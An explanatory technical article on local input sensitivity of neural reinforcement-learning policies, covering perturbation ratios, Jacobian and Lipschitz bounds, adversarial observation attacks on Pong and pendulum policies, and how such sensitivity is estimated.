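# Local input sensitivity of neural policies: perturbation ratios and adversarial robustness in deep reinforcement learning

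## Policies, observations and adversarial perturbations

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The program's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Local input sensitivity is how much the policy's output changes when its input changes slightly. Trained policies are often fragile. Someone who knows the network can compute a change to its input that is too faint for a person to notice but makes a policy that plays a video game well play it badly. A simple way to measure this fragility is the perturbation ratio, which is the change in the output divided by the size of a small disturbance to the observation. How reliably a low ratio indicates that a policy will withstand an attacker depends partly on what the attacker may do and on what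 counts as a small disturbance.

### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step the environment is in a state, which is a full description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out parts of the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action.

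Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested policies on two tasks that make useful running examples, because they differ in almost everything that bears on sensitivity. The first is a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and hold there. In the version that the Farama Foundation distributes with Gymnasium, its library of test environments, the observation is three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity. The action is a torque anywhere between −2 and 2 newton metres. With θ for the angle from upright, the reward at each step is

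−(θ² + 0.1 × (angular velocity)² + 0.001 × (torque)²).

The score at each step is 0, the best possible, when the rod is upright and still with no torque, and −π², or about −9.87, when it hangs straight down at rest.

The second task is Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the last four screen images as each observation, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The images were greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1, and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so each observation contained 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The game accepts six actions, but Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that each one moves the paddle up, moves it down or does nothing.

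The pendulum has continuous actions and Pong has discrete ones. A small change in the input can shift the pendulum's torque from 1.00 to 1.01, but it either leaves Pong's paddle command the same or switches it to a different one.

Policies can also be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. For example, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A stochastic policy outputs a probability for each action, or a probability distribution over torques, and the agent samples from it. Two other training methods common in this literature, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), produce stochastic policies. Under such a policy, a perturbed input may lower an action's probability from 90 to 70 per cent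 without changing the action the agent draws.

Training aims to maximise the return, which is the total reward over a whole run of the task. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. Researchers often leave out the discount when they test a trained policy. The total reward is called the clean return without interference and the attacked return under attack.

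### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is a list of small changes, one for each number in the observation, and a norm measures its overall size. The two most common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one number, and the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget ε is the maximum size, in the chosen norm, of the perturbation an attacker may use at each step. The observations the attacker can reach form a ball of radius ε around the true one. This ball is round in the ℓ2 norm but a box in the ℓ∞ norm, because there each number may change by up to ε regardless of the others.

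The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Shifting all 28,224 brightness values in the Pong input by 0.001 produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.001 and an ℓ2 size of 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168. Shifting only one pixel in one frame by 0.168 produces the same ℓ2 size, but an ℓ∞ size 168 times as large. A budget of "0.1" therefore means very little unless the norm and the number of inputs are known.

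Huang and colleagues used a third measure, the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes. To make attacks comparable across norms, they set the limit for each norm to the size of a perturbation that shifts every input value by ε. With ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 black values fully white. In one Pong frame, the best attack within such a limit was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

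### Adversarial examples and the observation attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong output. The idea comes from image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker slightly raises each input with a positive weight and slightly lowers each input with a negative weight, every change increases the sum, and the total effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

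Suppose a weighted sum has 28,224 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every input by 0.001 in the direction that increases the sum raises it by 0.28. Shifts of the same size in random directions typically change the sum by only about 0.0017, because they mostly cancel. The deliberate perturbation therefore has about 168 times the typical effect of a random one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same reasoning applies to common neural network designs because they behave linearly enough over short distances.

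In reinforcement learning, the attack takes place inside the loop between policy and environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this setting its standard form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the environment is in state s, an adversary replaces the true observation with another from an allowed set, usually a ball of radius ε. The policy computes its action from the false observation, and the environment applies that action to the true state s and moves on from there. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the same arrangement, with an ℓ∞ ball for continuous observations. They also specify that the reward is the true one and that the adversary knows the true state while the agent does not.

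If the rod is 0.05 radians to the right of upright and the adversary flips the sign of the sine, the policy observes a rod 0.05 radians to the left. It applies the torque that would be right for that rod, and the real one tips further over. The adversary does not act on the rod itself, so in this setting it can do damage only through the policy's choice of action. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation at one step affects the future only if it changes the decision at that step. This is the main reason to expect a measure of how far the policy's output moves to be informative about robustness.

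Random sensor noise differs from an adversarial perturbation, even within the same budget, because it arises without regard to the policy, while the adversary picks the worst point in the ball. If a policy keeps a certain expected return against every adversary with budget ε, it keeps at least that return under any sensor error that never exceeds ε. Keeping that return under random noise does not guarantee keeping it against an adversary, as the arithmetic of the weighted sum shows. Researchers still use random noise as a baseline. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on teams of agents, includes uniform noise to check whether unstructured disturbance is enough to cause safety violations.

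Changes to the environment's physics are a separate case. If somebody fits a heavier rod, the observations remain accurate, but the same torque leads to a different next state. Zhang and colleagues assign such cases to a different theory, robust Markov decision processes, in which the transition rules vary. A policy that ignored its observations and always applied the same torque would be immune to the observation attack, but the heavier rod would still change the resulting states.

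### How an attacker searches the ball

The attacker needs a way to find a harmful point in the ball. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the least computation. It starts from a loss, a number that rises as the network's output gets worse. A game-playing policy has no labels for the correct action, so Huang and colleagues treated the action that the network already preferred as correct and let the loss rise as that preference weakened. One backward pass then yields the gradient, which gives, for each input, the direction in which the loss climbs and how steeply. The method uses only the direction, moving every input by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

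DQN takes the action with the highest score. A small change in the input usually leaves that action unchanged, so the gradient of this step is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to perturb the input. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the scores into probabilities when computing the attack, but kept the policy deterministic when it played.

A single step is the best possible move if the loss is a straight slope across the whole ball. Where the loss curves, projected gradient descent does better. It takes a smaller step of the same kind, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the attacker moves the point back to the nearest one inside, which in the ℓ∞ case only means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a software library for attacks on policies, set the default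 at ten steps of size ε/10. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing; descending on the negative of the loss comes to the same thing.)

The search can stall on a minor peak in the loss, so attackers often restart it from random points in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did so 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better. However, they tested image classifiers rather than policies, and they conceded that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that a gradient-based search would miss. A search that finds no adversarial perturbation therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

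For continuous actions, the attacker can do without an invented "correct" action and instead maximise the distance between the policy's actions with and without the attack. Barbara and colleagues describe this as the usual substitute for the attacker's real aim, which is to lower the return. Minimising the return directly by gradient descent requires a known, differentiable model of the environment and its rewards, which is often unavailable. The substitute is myopic in that it treats each step separately, while other attacks plan ahead.

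### The first attacks on deep policies

Huang and colleagues were the first to attack trained policies in this way during play. They trained policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), kept up to three of the best for each combination of game and training method, and perturbed their inputs with the fast gradient sign method. In many cases an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Policies were vulnerable in all four games and with all three training methods, though those trained with DQN tended to be affected most. The attack often worked, though less effectively, when the adversary had no access to the target network and computed the perturbation on another policy trained for the same game.

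At that budget, rounding the attacked image to the usual 8 bits per pixel erases the perturbation, so the attacker has to alter the pixel values after any such rounding. The result is therefore strong evidence about the function the network computes, but weaker evidence about what someone could do by tampering with a scene in front of a camera.

Kos and Song, working independently at the same time, compared the fast gradient sign method with random noise on an A3C policy that played Pong from 42 by 42 pixel images. Noise drawn between 0 and 0.02 hardly affected play, and noise up to 0.05 ruined it. The attack succeeded with a budget of 0.001. The comparison is a little uneven because the noise could only brighten pixels, while the attack could also darken them. Still, the advantage expected from the weighted-sum argument is roughly √1,764 = 42 for an image of this size, and the observed gap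 is of that order.

They also varied the timing of the perturbations. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm, but perturbing only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high did far more, with about as many perturbations per game (120 against 125). The harm from a perturbation can therefore depend heavily on when it is applied.

Kos and Song then retrained the policy under noise or under attack, which made it more resistant to the fast gradient sign method, even when the perturbations were larger than those used in retraining. They warned that other attacks might still succeed. They also mapped, for a single frame, which action the network chose at nearby points in image space. After retraining, the patches of different actions looked, if anything, more broken up than before, an early hint that a policy can become resistant to one attack without becoming less sensitive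 to small changes in its input.

The literature has since spread well beyond Atari. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2021 to 2025, using a taxonomy that covers tampering with observations, environments, rewards, actions and models. They count perturbed observations among the most extensively studied attacks. More recent work also examines the adversarial robustness of world models, the learned simulators that some agents use for planning, and *ARB4WM* (2026) provides a benchmark for it. Defences have multiplied too, but Mohan and colleagues conclude that none works everywhere. In their tests of 192 combinations of attack and defence, some common defences reduced the agent's performance more than the attacks did.

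## The perturbation ratio and the quantities it approximates

Let π be the policy, s an observation and δ a perturbation. The perturbation ratio is

‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖ / ‖δ‖.

The double bars denote the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise. If a perturbation of size 0.1 changes the pendulum's torque from 1.00 to 1.20 newton metres, the ratio is 2.

A single perturbation ratio measures a policy's sensitivity at one observation to one perturbation. To describe sensitivity more broadly, researchers take the limit of the ratio as the perturbation shrinks to zero, or the largest ratio over all directions, over a neighbourhood, or over every possible input. These quantities can differ a hundredfold for the same policy.

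### From one perturbation to every input

The differences are easy to compute for a toy policy that observes two numbers, x and y, and outputs the action u = tanh(3x + 4y). The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and it is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. The action is therefore close to 1 when 3x + 4y is well above zero, close to −1 when it is well below, and changes quickly near the line 3x + 4y = 0.

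A perturbation δ can be written as tv, where v is a unit vector and t is the perturbation's length. For small t, the output changes by t·J(s)v plus terms that shrink faster than t, where J(s) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Dividing the size of this change by t gives the perturbation ratio, which therefore tends to ‖J(s)v‖ as t approaches 0. This limit is the factor by which the Jacobian stretches v. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) uses the same expansion to argue that the Jacobian governs how stable a network's predictions are under small enough perturbations.

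At the origin, the toy policy's Jacobian is the row (3, 4). In the direction (0.6, 0.8), the stretch is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. In the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The ratio is also zero for steps of any length in that direction, because 3x + 4y does not change along that line.

The largest stretch over all directions is the Jacobian's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. For a policy with one output, it is the length of the gradient, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) uses the same quantity to limit how far a small perturbation can move a network's output.

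Many networks contain ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and have no derivative at z = 0. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, handle these kinks with a generalised Jacobian, built from the Jacobians at nearby points where the derivative exists. They also show that software can compute the wrong derivative at a kink. The function 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. They prove that this error cannot occur for almost every choice of a ReLU network's weights.

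The derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small step, so it can overstate the effect of the finite step an attacker takes. At the origin, the toy policy's ratio in the steepest direction is tanh(0.05)/0.01 ≈ 5.0 for a step of 0.01, but only tanh(2.5)/0.5 ≈ 1.97 for a step of 0.5, because the output cannot exceed 1.

For the policy tanh(3x + 4y), the derivative badly understates the perturbation ratio at the point (1, 0). The sum 3x + 4y is 3 there, where tanh is nearly flat, so the derivative in the steepest direction is only 5 × (1 − tanh² 3) ≈ 0.05. A step of 0.5 straight towards the line 3x + 4y = 0 reduces the sum to 0.5 and the output from 0.995 to 0.462. This gives a ratio of 1.07, more than twenty times the derivative. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, make the general point that the Jacobian gives a local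 estimate of sensitivity but usually no meaningful guarantee.

Guaranteeing a limit on the change in output requires the largest ratio over all perturbations of s up to the budget ε. Such a perturbation cannot move the output from π(s) by more than ε times this ratio. At (1, 0) with a budget of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × 1.07 = 0.53, which equals the drop just computed.

The local Lipschitz constant, as Jordan and Dimakis define it, is the largest ratio between any two points in the neighbourhood, neither of which has to be s. Avant and Morgansen use the same name for the narrower quantity centred on s, so two papers can report different "local Lipschitz constants" for one network and both be right. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the two-point constant equals the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the region. If the region is a ball, the output changes along the straight line between two points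 no faster than the largest Jacobian norm allows, so their ratio cannot exceed that norm. Conversely, two points very close together at the steepest place can have a ratio as near to that norm as one likes.

Within the ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), the policy is steepest at the point nearest the changeover line, so the constant is 5 × (1 − tanh² 0.5) ≈ 3.93. This is well above 1.07 because the constant also covers pairs of points that both lie near the edge of the ball, whereas an attacker only compares points with s. The constant gives a valid but loose guarantee, since it allows the action to change by 0.5 × 3.93 ≈ 1.97, almost its full range.

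Extending the comparison to all inputs gives the global Lipschitz constant, which is 5 for this policy.

| Quantity, for a budget of 0.5 | At (0, 0) | At (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative in the steepest direction | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Ratio for a step of 0.5 in the worst direction | 1.97 | 1.07 |
| Largest ratio from s, for any step up to 0.5 | 5.00 | 1.07 |
| Local Lipschitz constant of the ball | 5.00 | 3.93 |
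| Global Lipschitz constant | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The derivative at s is at most the largest ratio from s, which is at most the local constant, which is at most the global constant. The ratio for a given step size can fall anywhere below the largest ratio from s.

Finding the attack that maximises the change in the action is closely related to calculating the policy's local Lipschitz constant, but the two are not identical, although Barbara and colleagues describe them as exactly the same calculation. In the left-hand column, an attacker at the origin with a budget of 0.5 moves the output furthest by using the whole budget, which gives a ratio of 1.97. The largest ratio, 5, occurs at steps too small to have any real effect. The harm to the policy depends on the size of the change in its output, which is the ratio multiplied by the size of the step.

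The global constant covers observations that nobody has tested, but its value is set by the point where the policy is most sensitive, even if the policy never encounters that point. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that global bounds can be arbitrarily loose for this reason. There is evidence that the gap between global and local sensitivity is large in practice, at least for image classifiers. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, followed a trained digit classifier along closed paths through image space and found it much less sensitive near its training images than away from them. For a policy, the comparable region is the set of observations it encounters while acting, though an attacker may be able to push it out of that region.

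Some good policies have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Barbara and colleagues point out that the best pendulum policy has sharp boundaries where the torque changes sign. If the torque switches instantly from −1 to 1, the policy's derivative is zero everywhere off the boundary, but a step of 0.001 across the boundary has a ratio of 2/0.001 = 2,000, and the ratio grows without bound as the step shrinks. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) warn that a global limit imposed during training can keep a policy from reaching the optimal solution.

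### Averages and maxima

Everything above concerns the largest ratio. Measuring with random perturbations gives the average ratio instead, and the gap between the two grows with the number of input dimensions.

Novak and colleagues derive the average for small Gaussian noise. If each of n inputs receives independent noise with variance v, the expected squared change in the output is about v‖J‖²_F, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. The expected squared size of the noise is nv. Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives a typical ratio of ‖J‖_F/√n. With a single output, the Frobenius norm equals the largest singular value, so the typical ratio is smaller than the maximum by a factor of √n. This factor is 1.4 for the toy policy and 168 for Pong, the same factor as between deliberate and random shifts in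 the weighted sum. When the observation is an image, a low average over random directions is therefore weak evidence about the worst direction. Novak and colleagues explicitly study average-case sensitivity, in contrast to work on adversarial examples.

Averaging over observations can also hide a rare observation where the policy is very sensitive. Suppose a run of 100 steps of the toy policy has 99 observations like (1, 0) and one at the origin. The steepest derivative averages 0.10 over the run but reaches 5 at the origin. An attacker who can choose when to attack, as Kos and Song's did in Pong, will wait for that step.

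Any average also depends on which perturbations it includes. Kwak and Hwang compare training methods that penalise a policy for acting differently in "similar" states. One earlier method, CAPS, generates similar states by adding Gaussian noise to the current state. Another, L2C2, scales the neighbourhood to the distance between the current state and the next. Their own method uses states that could have followed from the same previous state, because they argue that noise that ignores the system's dynamics produces states that never occur. This choice is sensible for reducing jitter but less suitable for judging an attack, since an adversary has no reason to restrict itself to observations that the dynamics would produce.

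Several of these methods also penalise the change in action from one time step to the next. This differs from measuring input sensitivity at a fixed state, because the state also changes between steps. A policy can act smoothly over time just because its surroundings change slowly, and still change its action sharply in response to a false observation.

### What changes the number but not the behaviour

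The ratio has units, so its value depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a programmer feeds the pendulum policy its angular velocity in degrees per second instead of radians per second, and divides the matching weights by 57.3 to compensate. The policy behaves exactly as before, but its derivative with respect to that input is 57.3 times smaller. A Pong policy that takes brightness from 0 to 255 has a ratio 255 times smaller than the same policy with brightness from 0 to 1. Shu and Zhu (2019) show in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that, in general, multiplying the inputs by k divides the norm of the Jacobian by k.

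If all inputs share one unit, changing that unit doesn't matter as long as the budget changes with it, because the product of ratio and budget stays the same. Mixed units are harder to handle. The pendulum's observation combines a sine and a cosine with a velocity, and there is no natural way to decide what change in velocity is as large as a change of 0.1 in the sine.

Most training code normalises the observation, typically by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that x and y have zero means and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. In the normalised inputs x′ and y′, the toy policy becomes tanh(6x′ + 2y′). The steepest derivative at the origin rises from 5 to √40 ≈ 6.3, and the worst direction shifts from leaning towards y to pointing mostly along x. The policy still maps every physical situation to the same action, but normalisation changes which perturbations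 count as equally large. Zhang and colleagues measure their budgets for simulated robots on normalised observations, so their 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper is a fraction of each input's standard deviation, not a fixed number of radians or metres.

One way to remove the overall scale is to use relative changes. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the condition number from numerical analysis, the fractional change in the output divided by the fractional change in the input. This is awkward for control because a well-balanced pendulum needs almost no torque, so the fractional change in torque becomes very large just when the policy is performing best. Shu and Zhu go further and measure a perturbation by how much it alters the model's predicted probabilities. This makes their result independent of the units, but the size of a perturbation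 then no longer corresponds to a sensor error or an attacker's budget.

Even with the units fixed, the largest derivative depends on the norm used to measure the input. For the toy policy at the origin, it is 5 under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ it is 3 + 4 = 7, because the attacker may change both inputs by the full amount. Under ℓ1 it is 4, because the limit applies to the total change and changing only y has the largest effect. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses the standard inequalities between norms to convert a guarantee in one norm into a guarantee in another. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ2 size, so an output limit that holds for every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε also holds for every ℓ2 perturbation of that size. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ introduces a factor of √n, because the ℓ2 size of a perturbation to n inputs can be up to √n times its ℓ∞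 size. For a Pong network, √n is 168, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.001 could in principle change the output by 10 × 168 × 0.001 = 1.68 if the network's ℓ2 constant is 10.

The scale of the output raises the same issue, which has physical consequences for robots. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) studies humanoids whose policy sets target positions for the joints. The target is the network's output times a scale factor α, and a simple controller applies a torque of K_p times the gap between target and actual position, plus damping. If a single joint moves slightly and the policy sees its true new position, the torque changes by −K_p(1 − αJ) per radian, where J is the network's Jacobian. K_p(1 − αJ) is a stiffness, in newton metres per radian, which an engineer can compare with a specification. Doubling the network's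 output and halving α doubles J but does not change the stiffness. When J is zero, the stiffness is K_p, because the policy holds its target still while the controller pulls the joint back towards it. A robot that should yield to a push therefore needs a policy that responds to the push.

### Actions, scores, probabilities and values

For the pendulum, the output is the torque itself. For a Pong policy, the numerator can be measured on several different outputs, which can give very different ratios. The network first computes a score for each action, and a softmax function may then convert the scores into probabilities. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½ in every ℓp norm, whereas earlier analyses typically assumed 1 for ℓ2. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of L, the probabilities for the same policy therefore have one of at most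 L/2.

The actual reduction varies greatly between observations. With two actions and equal scores, raising one score by 1 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If one action leads by 10, raising the other's score by 1 changes the probabilities by less than 0.0001. Whether one measures scores or probabilities can also affect what the measurement predicts. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities correlated with how well classifiers did on new images, and that the Jacobian of the scores was less informative. If an agent always takes the top-scoring action, neither quantity directly measures changes in its action. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises their perturbation ratio a hundredfold without changing any action.

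Measuring how much a stochastic policy changes requires a distance between distributions. Zhang and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easier to compute and gives an upper limit on the total variation distance. For a torque drawn from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence after a perturbation δ is (Δμ)²/(2σ²), where Δμ is the shift in the mean. For any smooth policy, this divergence divided by ‖δ‖ goes to zero as δ shrinks, so a meaningful ratio must use the square root of the divergence. Halving σ doubles that ratio, even if the mean torque responds to the observation in the same way.

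Sensitivity is most likely to mislead when it is measured on the value estimate, a prediction of future reward that many agents learn alongside the policy. A perturbation can sharply lower this prediction without changing the action. Zhang and colleagues explain that the value estimate for a false observation predicts the reward from actually being in that state, but the attacked agent is still in its true state. They tested an attack that searched for the observation with the lowest predicted value. It lowered the average return of an ordinary policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, only from 4,620 to 4,589. An attack with the same budget, guided by an estimate of each action's value in the true state, lowered it to 914. The value estimate's sensitivity is therefore poor evidence of whether a policy is fragile or robust.

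### The inference from a low ratio to robustness

Barbara and colleagues write that policies with a smaller Lipschitz bound are likely to be more robust to small attacks, and Kwak and Hwang say that a lower Lipschitz constant improves robustness to noise. This is plausible, because an attacker has little influence over a policy whose output hardly changes. But the perturbation ratio describes the policy at one instant, while robustness concerns the reward collected over a whole run, so inferring robustness from the ratio requires five premises.

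1. **The estimate is close to the true maximum.** A search reports the largest ratio it has found. At (1, 0), a search limited to steps of 0.01 would report about 0.05 and miss the 1.07 at a step of 0.5.
2. **A small change in the output leaves the action nearly the same.** This is true by definition if the output is a torque. If it is a set of scores and two actions are almost tied, a tiny change can turn "up" into "down".
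3. **A nearly unchanged action costs little reward.** Slightly too little torque usually costs almost nothing, but near the top of the swing it may decide whether the pendulum gets over or falls back.
4. **This holds along the whole trajectory.** Each altered action leads to a slightly different state, where the attacker can strike again. The small errors may die out, or they may build on each other.
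5. **The norm ball contains the perturbations that matter.** Moving a whole Pong image sideways by one pixel can be a large change in every norm, although a person would barely notice it.

If the first four premises hold, the policy keeps most of its return against any attacker confined to the ball. The fifth premise extends this conclusion to the attackers and faults a deployed policy would face. If any premise is false, the low ratio is no longer a reason to think the policy is robust, but that doesn't show the policy is fragile.

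## How the ratio is estimated for a trained policy

A low perturbation ratio is evidence of low sensitivity only if the search that produced it came close to the true maximum. This premise, the first of the five, is hard to satisfy for a large network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers of weights and ReLU units between them. Unless P = NP, every exact method therefore takes more than polynomial time on some networks. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that Jordan and Dimakis also ruled out good approximations in general, assuming a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

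Researchers therefore bound the maximum from below and above. The maximum is at least as large as the ratio for any pair of inputs, so the largest ratio found by a search is an empirical lower bound. A proof based on the network's weights can give a certified upper bound, which the ratio cannot exceed. A lower bound that is far too low makes a fragile policy look robust, while an upper bound that is far too high only fails to show that a robust policy is robust.

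### Random perturbations

The simplest estimator computes the action at s, then takes k steps of fixed length from s, each in a random direction. For each step, it computes the new action and divides the change in action by the step length. It keeps the largest ratio. This takes k + 1 runs of the network and no gradients, so it works even on a policy that the tester can only query. Apart from rounding, any error makes the estimate too low.

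The size of the error depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the policy has a single output w·s, a weighted sum of the observation. The largest ratio is ‖w‖, and a perturbation in a random direction has a ratio of ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between that direction and w. With n inputs, the cosine behaves almost like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n, so its average absolute value is about 0.80/√n. For Pong's 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, √n is 168, and one random direction understates the maximum about 210-fold. (The factor of 168 in the previous section was for the root mean square, which is a little larger than the average.)

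Trying more random directions hardly improves the estimate. The largest of a thousand absolute values from a normal distribution is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, so the largest ratio found in a thousand random directions is still about fifty times smaller than the maximum. Finding a ratio one tenth of the maximum would take more than 10⁶⁰ random directions.

The same procedure works well for the pendulum, which has three inputs. In three dimensions the absolute cosine is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a single random direction gives half the maximum on average, and the best of a thousand is typically within about 0.1 per cent of the maximum. Random perturbations therefore estimate the ratio reasonably well for a policy with a handful of sensor readings, but very poorly for one that takes images as input.

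### The Jacobian norm

Gradients show which direction of small perturbation changes the policy's output most. For a policy with one output, a single backward pass gives the gradient at s, and the gradient's length is the largest ratio for very small steps. For a Pong network with six action scores, six backward passes give the Jacobian, a 6 by 28,224 matrix. Its largest singular value, which a standard routine can compute, is then the largest ratio for very small steps.

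Some robot policies output long sequences of actions, so computing the full Jacobian J takes a lot of computation. Power iteration estimates the ratio without it. It starts with a random unit vector v, computes Jv, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, computes both products without writing out J. After the last round, ‖Jv‖ is the estimate.

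Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. If the singular values are 5 and 1 and v starts midway between the two directions, the estimate is 3.61 at the start and 4.996 after one round. Luo and colleagues bound the error after T rounds by a constant times (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. Convergence is slow if σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, but this matters little because a perturbation in either direction then has nearly the largest effect.

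The estimate never exceeds the true Jacobian norm, because that norm is the most the Jacobian can stretch any unit vector. The norm can be much smaller than the largest ratio from s, as it was for the toy policy at (1, 0).

### Gradient ascent on the ratio

A search over finite steps can find what the derivative misses. Barbara and colleagues choose the observation x and the perturbation v together, using gradient ascent to maximise

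‖π(x + v) − π(x)‖ / ‖v‖

over all x in a bounded region and all v no longer than ε. To test a particular observation, one keeps x fixed and varies only v. The search starts from a random v other than zero, where the ratio is undefined. It then computes the gradient of the ratio, takes a step uphill, shrinks v if it has left the ball and repeats. Fifty steps from each of twenty starting points require a thousand gradient computations, and the result is again an empirical lower bound.

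The largest ratio and the largest change in the action can occur at different step sizes, as they did for the toy policy at the origin. A tester should therefore maximise the numerator alone to find how far an attacker can move the action, and maximise the ratio to estimate a Lipschitz constant.

Scaman and Virmaux point out that gradient methods cannot find the point with the largest Jacobian norm in a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear and its Jacobian is constant on each piece. The gradient of the norm is therefore zero and gives no search direction. The ratio for a finite step v still varies with the direction of v and, if x and x + v lie on different pieces, with x as well.

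Scaman and Virmaux also checked how close such estimates come to the true constant, which is rarely done. They trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a random smooth function. With only two inputs, a fine grid can cover the whole input space, so its result is close to the true constant. They compared the grid's result with the largest value at the data points, the result of simulated annealing (a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local peak), and two upper bounds.

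| Layers | Data points | Annealing | Grid search | SeqLip (upper bound) | Product of layer norms (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 5.80 | 7.10 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.40 | 5.27 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 5.77 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

For the ten-layer network, annealing found only a third of the true value, and the data points gave 59 per cent of it. Both searches were over a plane, where a grid could be used to measure how much they missed. No such grid is available for an image policy.

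### Certified upper bounds

The oldest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Each layer stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, and the usual activation functions, such as ReLU and tanh, never increase distances, so the network stretches the difference between two inputs by at most this product. Computing the bound takes one power iteration per layer. The bound holds for every input, so it doesn't require choosing states to test.

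The product of the layer norms is often far larger than the true gain because the two are equal only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose a first layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and a second multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10. Their matrices, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), each have a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But together the layers leave both inputs unchanged, so the true gain is 1. Putting ReLU units between the layers doesn't change either number.

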